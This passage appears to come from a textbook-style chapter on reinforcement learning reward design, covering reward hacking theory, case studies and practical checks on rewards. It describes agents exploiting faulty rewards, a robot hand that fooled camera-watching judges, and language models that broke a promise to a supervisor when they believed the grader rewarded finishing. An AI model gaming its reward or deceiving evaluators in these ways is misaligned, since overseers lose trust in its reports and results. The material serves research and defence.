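In the follow-up paper on generalised reward matching, Forbes and colleagues let the designer choose when the program takes each bonus back. With a delay of D steps, the reward at step t becomes

F_t − F_(t−D)/γ^D

and the program settles whatever is left at the end of the episode. With D = 1 and γ = 0.99, a steady bonus of 0.1 turns into 0.1 − 0.101 = −0.001 per step, so only a rise in novelty earns anything. With D = 10, the agent keeps each bonus for ten steps and then loses about 1.11 times as much.

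The table shows how the methods performed in DoorKey with the α/n bonus. It gives the average number of steps per episode after training, with the training steps needed to reach that average in brackets. All the converted bonuses are averaged versions.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 35.9 (2.95 million) | never learned |
| Goal and bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
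| Bonus taken back at the end | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |
| Bonus taken back after 10 steps | 36.8 (1.85 million) | 38.0 (1.19 million) |
| Bonus taken back after 1 step | 36.9 (not compared here) | 37.5 (1.67 million) |

The results fit the calculation about waiting. With the small bonus, an agent never gains by waiting beside the goal, and all the agents are about equally fast. With the larger bonus, an agent that keeps its bonuses takes 62 steps to finish a task that others finish in about 38. The figures seem to come from one training run per method, with 16 parallel processes, so they do not show how much the results would vary between runs.

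Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran that check on reward matching, with ten runs each, and got mixed results. They recorded how often each trained agent occupied each square and added up the differences from the agent without a bonus. This total, the policy divergence, runs from 0, when both agents spend their time in the same squares, to 2, when they share no squares. A score of 0.4 means a fifth of the agent's steps fall in different places. In each cell, the first figure is for the plain bonus and the second is for the bonus with reward matching.

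| Bonus | DoorKey, 8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Curiosity module | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

Reward matching brought the agent closer to its ordinary behaviour in only five of the twelve comparisons. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the best policy. A high score is not always bad. In the empty room, the entropy bonus with reward matching led to the best route, while the agent without a bonus sometimes took a slower one. The table does not show how much two agents trained without a bonus differ from each other, so it is hard to tell which differences are due to chance.

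Reward matching also had mixed results. With a count bonus, it raised the number of successful runs in the large DoorKey world from four to six out of ten, but in the room with two doors the number fell from ten to seven. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had also set the plain count bonus ten times higher than the reward-matched one in that room, and twenty times higher in FourRooms, so reward matching may not be responsible for the whole difference.

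### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Subtracting the bonus at the end fails badly in long episodes. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the final subtraction is about 17 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is about 229,000, although the agent has collected only 100 in bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with long episodes, where agents trained this way never scored a point.

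One new method lets the agent keep a bonus unless it would change which actions look best for the task. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. Suppose that at some junction these estimates average 0.50 and 0.20, or 0.70 in total. Turning towards a television is slightly worse for the task, at 0.45, but it earns an immediate bonus of 0.15 and leads to further bonuses worth 0.18. Its total is 0.78, so it looks better than average. The program cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.07, which brings the total to just under 0.70. If an action is at least as good as average for the task but its total is below 0.70, the program raises its bonus to close the gap.

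The agent can still earn different bonuses for different actions, which the earlier conversions prevent. The method also works in tasks without episodes. Its guarantee assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried a version that phases in the correction.

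They compared the methods in *Montezuma's Revenge* using random network distillation as the bonus. Reward matching with a delay of one step did worse than the plain bonus. Behboudian and colleagues' method did well at first, but its score dropped as it reduced the bonus towards zero halfway through training, and never recovered. All three versions of the new method did better than these two repairs, but only the phased-in version with the full-sized bonus beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). This is modest evidence, because testing three versions makes it more likely that at least one will reach significance by chance.

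A bonus should sometimes change the best policy. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping that preserves the best policy could not have saved their bird, whose planning led it to get stuck when it was rewarded only for eating. It needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently, because each new worm appeared in an unknown place. A robot that must find one fixed exit needs the bonus only until it knows the way, so the designer can let the bonus fade or have the program take it back. A robot that searches a building for people who keep moving is more like the bird, and may need its bonus for as long as it works.

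## When the designer cannot write the whole reward

The designer of a robot that searches buildings for people might reward it for finding someone, moving smoothly and entering new rooms, and penalise it for collisions and wasted time. This reward has no term for stairs or water, so a robot that reaches a wet staircase will take whichever route earns the most, which may be down the stairs. The designer can add a penalty for wet floors, but only after thinking of them, and the next building may have another hazard the designer did not anticipate, such as glass doors.

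Each new term also needs a weight. If the penalty for wet floors is too large, the robot will stay out of a flooded room where someone needs help. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that with almost any reward, even one with many sensible terms, an agent could earn more while doing worse.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is safe but gives the agent nothing to learn from, and one that ranks every policy as the designer would is already a complete reward. Any other proxy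 is hackable, however many terms it has.

The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum:

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy determines these counts, and the reward function only weights them.

A two-room environment shows the consequence. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, chooses at each step which room to be in next, and has γ = 0.5. Suppose the true reward is 0 for staying in the left room, 3 for crossing from left to right, 2 for crossing back and 2 for staying in the right room. The proxy is the same except that it gives 1 for staying in the right room. An agent that never crosses has a visit count of 1 for staying left and 1 for staying right, so its true return is 0 + 2 = 2 and its proxy return is 0 + 1 = 1.

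| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the left room | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never cross | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Always go to the right room | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Cross at every step | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Go to the left room, then leave it with probability 0.1 per step | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The first four policies are deterministic, and the proxy doesn't reverse the true ranking of any two of them, though it ties two that the true reward separates. The last policy sometimes chooses at random, and the proxy wrongly ranks it above never crossing. An agent that switched from never crossing to this policy would raise its proxy reward from 1 to 1.57 but lower its true reward from 2 to 1.57.

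In this environment, two numbers describe a policy's visit counts, so each policy is a point on a map, and the policies together fill a solid region of it. Because the return is a weighted sum of the visit counts, each reward can be drawn as a plane above the map, with its height showing the return. If the planes for two rewards tilt in different directions, some small step from any point inside the region leads up one plane and down the other. No such step exists if the planes tilt in the same direction or if either is level. Larger environments need more numbers, but the argument is the same.

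Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. It holds because both sets still contain an open region of the policy space.

Useful proxies exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random. A designer can find one by starting with the true reward and changing it gradually until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies have equal returns, so the reward ties them without reversing any pair. In the two rooms, such a proxy can tie two of the four non-random policies, but any reward that ties three of them ties all four.

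Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. Suppose the owner values each room at 1. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that the owner values more. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward with the wrong weights can also be safe. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

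Most trained robots choose actions with some randomness, so the finite case is of little help to their designers. But the theorem doesn't measure how much true reward an agent would lose, or how likely training is to find the bad policy. The definition also counts reversals that hardly matter. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and score badly at dishes, but Skalse and colleagues consider it very unlikely to discover such a policy during training. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before relying on it.

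Maximising a proxy reward that leaves out some of the features a person cares about can push the true reward arbitrarily low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that this can happen if each feature brings diminishing benefits and increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others.

### Larger networks and a faulty traffic reward

The harm a faulty reward does also depends on the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on these rewards.

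In one traffic task, a network controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which earned more reward. For example, suppose 19 cars are driving at 20 metres per second. If a twentieth merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If the twentieth stops on the ramp instead, the average is 19, even though its passengers never arrive.

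Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward suddenly rose and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues found a drop in true reward for five of the nine proxies, and a sudden change in behaviour for four of those five. The true reward fell for one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the one that measured speed only near the merge. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a designer should worry about what a term measures before fine-tuning its weight.

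Checking whether the proxy and the true reward rise together would not have been enough to catch these faults. In most of the harmful cases, the two were positively correlated across runs, even after training. The exception was the highway merge, where the correlation was negative. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

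Those networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and later work does not support a simple rule that larger agents exploit more. In the grid-world boat race, for example, language models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the same useless back-and-forth. How often an agent tries an exploit before training also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads. If a fraction p of attempts show the behaviour and their average normalised advantage is A, each batch of training raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

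κη · p · A

where κη is a constant of the training method. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, then A = (1 − p)g, because the behaviour itself raises the average. The speed is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when 1% of attempts show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do.

An exploit that starts in 1% of attempts will therefore spread slowly at first and about 25 times faster once it is common. A designer who watches only early training could easily dismiss it. An agent skilled enough to find the exploit more often from the start would skip most of the slow phase. The formula also applies to good behaviours, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a behaviour's initial frequency and advantage together predicted its spread better than initial frequency alone.

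### Treating the written reward as evidence

If the designer can't list everything, the robot can at least take the list less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

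Here w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote and w* for the weights the designer should have written. φ lists the features of the robot's route in the training environment when it follows w̃, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, so w* · φ is the true reward for that route. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given w̃.

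The test world, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the squares in the test maps are lava. No training route crosses lava, so every possible weight for lava fits the written reward equally well. The robot can estimate the weight for grass with fair confidence, but not the weight for lava.

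The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each dirt square gives a reward of −1, the direct route crosses five dirt squares and one lava square, and the detour crosses nine dirt squares. The designer's formula gives lava a weight of 0, and the robot considers −10, 0 and 4 as possible weights.

| How the robot plans | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | −5 | −9 | through the lava |
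| Uses the average of the possible weights | −7 | −9 | through the lava |
| Assumes the worst possible weight | −15 | −9 | detour |

In simulation, robots that assumed the worst crossed lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had no lava detector and the robots had only raw sensor readings. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target, and the cautious robot did worse because inference was harder from labels than from raw readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave the same readings in training but different readings on lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

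A robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which is difficult if it is working alone in a building. The method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly during the inference, and it assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

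Inverse reward design protects against surprises after training, provided that the written reward worked during training. It would not help the gliding robot, which already circles in the training maze. The calculation assumes that behaviour under the written reward is roughly what the designer wanted in that maze, so it would assign value to laps.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

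A designer can avoid writing a formula by showing the robot what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone do the task and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. A few drives from the start of the maze to the exit would be strong evidence against any reward that makes circling optimal, because the driver never circles.

The program can still infer the wrong goal. In *Human-Centric Reward Design*, Du (2023) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers door B and opens it. Du proposes rewarding the robot for increasing the person's empowerment, or influence over what happens next, so that it doesn't have to guess the goal. The robot then opens both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, since one is too small for the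 person and the other leads to the same place as C.

Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, and people can often judge a performance that they couldn't give. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents from such judgements. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of the agent and chose the one closer to the goal. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, the agent trained on that reward, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips. If the network gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

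1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the person's actual choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward formula for a backflip would have been much harder.

The method rewards whatever looks right to the judge. In another task, a robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched it from a single camera angle. Dharna and colleagues recount how it learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the judges. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. People had chosen the clips that looked like grasping, and training reinforced whatever the hand did in them, so the behaviour required no intention to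 deceive. The fix depended on somebody noticing the problem. In a maze with a camera only at the exit, a robot could fool its judges just by driving out of view.

A learned reward can also fail when the agent starts behaving in ways that people never judged. Pan and colleagues list several cases from other studies. An agent playing *Pong* learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. Language models that trained too long against a learned reward wrote summaries that people considered worse. On some Atari games, agents trained against a fixed learned reward ended up with high predicted scores but low real ones. Asking people for new comparisons during training can correct such errors, but it takes their time, and they may disagree. In a simulated playroom where Du tested automatic judges of success, people were only about 88% accurate because they disagreed with one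 another.

### Rewards written by language models

Experts usually tune a reward by trial and error, and a language model can do much of this work. Ma and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a system called Eureka, which works in rounds:

1. The language model GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions as program code.
2. Eureka trains an agent on each one and measures the result with a separate score for the task, such as how fast a robot runs.
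3. GPT-4 receives the code of the best reward, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka has tried 80 reward functions. Across 29 simulated tasks, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83%, with an average improvement of 52%. Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

Singh and colleagues' search through 54,000 candidate rewards worked in the same way. GPT-4 makes the search practical because its first guesses are sensible. In the gliding maze, if the score were the share of episodes that end at the exit, Eureka would reject the glide reward of 1 with an exit bonus of 50 as soon as the agent trained on it settled into circling. But somebody still has to write the score. If the score ignores wall contact, Eureka may select a reward that trains the robot to scrape along the walls to get out quickly.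 Eureka also needs a simulator that contains whatever the robot will meet later, so it offers no protection against the wet staircase.

Language models can also judge behaviour while the agent trains. Du used GPT-3 to suggest sensible goals in the survival game Crafter. The agent earned a reward when a description of what it had done closely resembled one of the suggestions. Similar wording caused false rewards. When the agent chopped down a tree, for example, it usually also earned the reward for chopping grass.

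In *Motif*, a 2023 paper, Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack and used its choices to train a reward function. In one task, the agent also earned a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat something that causes hallucinations, which could make other creatures look like the Oracle, and the game's check for success accepted them. The researchers blamed the combination of the two rewards. Each could lead to acceptable behaviour by itself, so a designer who tests them separately would miss the problem.

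*When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that reward code generated by a language model also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so a term the model adds as guidance can change which policy is best. Using a model to help learn a potential avoids this, but it does not supply the terms the designer forgot.

### Models that learn to seek reward

Unlike the maze robot, which circles without any notion of a reward, a language model may have beliefs about the process that scores it (the "grader") and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

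To separate the grader's preferences from those of company leadership, researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

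| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the result by 16 percentage points at the early stage and 78 at the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied by test. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points normally and 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

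Designers usually deal with a faulty proxy by training in more varied situations, including some where the proxy and the real goal conflict. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work against reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in every situation. More variety could even make the problem worse. In a simple mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, formally describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested this account on different training set-ups and models, and expect such measurements to help researchers check claims that so far rest mostly on qualitative argument.

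Reward-seeking does not appear in every model trained this way. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to repeat the experiment did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Because the two experiments used different models and training runs, we can't tell from them which features of training produce reward-seeking.

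## Testing a reward before and after training

People who know reinforcement learning well can tune a reward until the agent seems to behave correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in the field, most of them doctoral students, to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the last step, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

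The best policy was the right one for 83% of the submitted rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. With the food nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry.

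By a rough calculation, an agent that stays and drinks averages a reward of about 0.44 per step. An agent that sets out for the food becomes thirsty on the way 61% of the time and has to turn back, so its trips average only about 0.39 per step, and staying earns more. If the food is three steps away, the trips average about 0.62, and the same reward works.

Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how people choose reward values. In their study, 83% of participants judged how good each state was and set its reward to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants added rewards to guide the agent, although every available algorithm could learn from the task's own score.

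Many participants also seem to have fitted their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With a deep version of Q-learning, for example, an agent trained on one discarded reward spent 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1,031 for the reward submitted in its place. The researchers used their own settings for this test, so it does not show whether the submitted rewards did better with the participants' settings.

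A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. For each γ, they ranked the rewards by how much hunger the agents avoided during training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers advise designers to define one reward that states the task and another that they can tune to speed up learning.

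### Add up the reward around every loop

The designer can do the first check by hand, using only the reward function. For every term that can be positive, the designer checks whether the agent can return to an earlier situation and collect it again. If so, the designer adds up all the rewards and penalties around the shortest loop that collects that term. Standing still is a loop of one step, and moving back and forth is a loop of two.

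A positive total reward for a loop doesn't prove that the reward is faulty, because the agent may earn more by finishing the task. The designer has to compare the two, as in the threshold for circling. The small walking robot, for example, could earn reward by circling but earned more by leaving. If chance is involved, as it is with thirst, the designer can compare the average reward per step.

This check catches circling, hovering and dithering before anyone spends time on training. It misses loops that depend on something the designer has not noticed, such as targets that reappear, and it can't show that the reward lacks a term for wet stairs. It is also hard to apply to a reward computed by a neural network, because such a reward has no list of terms. The designer can still use that reward to score recorded runs.

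### Rank a few trajectories by hand

A trajectory is the record of one run. The designer writes out a few very different trajectories, ranks them by preference, and then calculates their returns. The table shows this for the gliding maze, with a glide reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and an exit 20 steps away, assuming that a crash ends the episode. It lists the trajectories in the designer's order, best first.

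| Trajectory | Return, exit bonus 50 | Return, exit bonus 150 | Return, exit bonus 150 and crash penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | 59.5 | 142.1 | 142.1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle forever | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crash after ten clean steps | 9.6 | 9.6 | −8.5 |
| Agreement with the designer | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The larger bonus puts the exit first but still leaves a crash ahead of standing still, which the penalty corrects. The last row uses a score that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P pairs of trajectories are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, the score is

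(P − Q)/(P + Q)

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A score of 0.67 can be harmless, as it is here, where the only disagreement is over the order of standing still and circling. But a reward that ranked standing still just above walking to the exit would also score 0.67, and the robot's best policy under that reward would be never to move. The designer therefore needs to check which pairs disagree.

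Published rewards often fail this test. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes the higher return.

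They then measured how much risk each reward accepts. Suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, as in an example by Muslimani and colleagues. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability p of a safe trip satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. This reward ranks all three outcomes correctly but still favours driving if up to one trip in six ends in a crash. Of the nine published rewards, none required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

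A designer might argue for a small crash penalty because a large one teaches an untrained agent not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

These two comparisons belong to a list of eight checks. Failing one of the first four shows a problem with the reward, and failing one of the last four is a warning.

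| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving, as well as measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 did, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred the crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable risk? | 0 of 9 |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | No drastic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
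| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper give the reward, γ, the ending conditions and the length of a step? | 1 of 10 did |

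Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the drastic loopholes. If so, it helped, but it evidently left the faults in how the rewards rank crashes.

Two small studies tested whether the agreement score helps people. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the food and water grid. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The score came from a ranking of 12 trajectories by the task's own measure, so that ranking was more consistent than a person's might be.

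The second study (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) was closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designers had seen the score and in 20% when they had not. Both figures are uncertain because each group had only five or six designers. Designers with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

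Ranking misses any behaviour that is not on the list, so the list should be varied. In the food and water grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. The trajectories on the list should all start from the same state, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change their ranking.

It also helps to write a few simple programs that cheat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does this for a standard test in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Programs that made it hop backwards or rock in place earned at least 75% of the available reward.

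If a learned reward judges videos of a robot, the designer can test it on mistakes the robot makes before training. *CriticHack* (2026) describes such a check for robots that sometimes handle the wrong object. The designer collects one batch of runs from the initial policy, scores each run, and rejects the reward if wrong-object runs score higher on average than the runs they compete with. This takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training. The check can't catch a trick the robot learns later, because it only uses mistakes the robot already makes.

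Designers who train language models can run a similar test on the programs that mark the models' answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends giving such a program many unusual wrong answers before training and counting how many it accepts.

### Solve a small version exactly

An exact solution covers every possible policy, including those the designer did not think of. The usual method, value iteration, starts by giving every state a value of 0. For each action in a state, it adds the action's reward to γ times the value of the next state, and the highest total becomes the state's new value. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The action with the highest total in each state then gives the optimal policy. A computer can do this in a moment for a maze of a few dozen squares.

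*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows why this is worth doing. Its five-by-five grid has a goal eight steps from the start and two pits, each four steps from the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and reaching either the goal or a pit ends the episode. Each step that doesn't end the episode gives a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95. The pits normally carry a penalty of 10, but students can change it to a reward.

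The direct route to the goal has a return of 6.38. With a pit reward of R, walking into a pit has a return of 0.95³R − 0.29, so the pit has the higher return when R exceeds about 7.77. Jueng trained ten Q-learning agents with a pit reward on each side of this threshold.

| Pit reward | Return for the goal | Return for the pit | Optimal policy | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | go to the goal | go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
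| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | go to a pit | go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the causes are different. With a reward of 5, the agents explored too little because they kept falling into the nearby pits, which ended the episode before they could discover the goal. The designer can fix this by helping them explore, for example by starting some episodes next to the goal. With a reward of 20, the agents learned the behaviour that maximises their reward. Better exploration would not change that behaviour, so the designer has to lower the pit reward below the threshold. Jueng admits to first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

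The threshold also depends on γ. At γ = 0.8, it falls to about 3.8, so a pit reward of 5 makes the pit the true optimum. The designer should therefore solve the small version with the γ that training will use.

An exact solution shows which behaviour maximises the reward, but not whether an agent will learn it. A pit reward of 5 passes this check, and all ten agents still failed. The small version must also include whatever causes the problem. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study would have passed with the food and water in neighbouring corners, so it is best to solve the most spread-out layout as well.

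### Watch the trained agent and measure success separately

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that most recorded cases of reward hacking came to light only after training or deployment. The first step after training is therefore to watch some complete runs. If the robot does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return for that run, then changing the run as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour and calculating the return again. In the maze, this means cutting out the laps. If the run with the laps has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

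When the robot does something that looks impossible, such as passing through a wall, a short program can make it repeat the same moves. If the robot passes through the wall again, the simulator is at fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes this test in its advice on debugging.

People who watch videos of a trained agent can miss problems that a camera doesn't show, such as excessive force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated videos of trained robots for how well they completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated well with the standard scores for robot arms handling objects (0.78), but only weakly for care robots (0.36)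 and humanoids (0.26).

The designer therefore also needs measurements that are not part of the reward. For the maze, these could be the share of runs that reach the exit, the number of wall contacts and the time taken.

A success measure can also be wrong. Nine of the humanoid's trained policies scored above 75% on the success measure for walking and crawling, but the raters considered all nine unnatural. Designers are more likely to notice such a problem if they use several measures. It also helps to hold one measure back until the reward is final, because a designer who keeps adjusting the reward to improve a measure may fit the reward to that measure.

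### Remove terms, then change the maze

The designer can find out what each term does by setting one term at a time to zero and training again. Suppose the exit bonus in the gliding maze is 50 and the trained robot circles. If it still circles when trained without the bonus, the bonus was too small to change its behaviour. If it heads for the exit when trained without the glide reward, the glide reward caused the circling.

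Removing one reward term at a time also catches faults that need two terms together, because removing either one stops the behaviour. It can miss a fault that each of two terms can cause on its own. If a robot earns reward for clean movement and for speed, it may keep circling when the designer removes either term, so neither will appear to be the cause.

Each version needs several training runs, because some agents get stuck by chance. Booth and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the most important comparisons with a second algorithm and another value of γ. This check takes the most compute, so it makes sense to do the calculations first.

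The next step is to test the reward in new mazes, and the hardest ones are not always the most useful. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks new environments for a designer to check. The method helped simulated designers more than picking environments at random or picking the most difficult ones. In one case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

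An agent can fail in a new maze even when the reward is right, because it may have learned the wrong goal, like the mouse that ran to the corner. If walking to the exit would have earned a higher return than what the agent did, the agent needs more varied training. If it would have earned a lower return, the reward needs changing.

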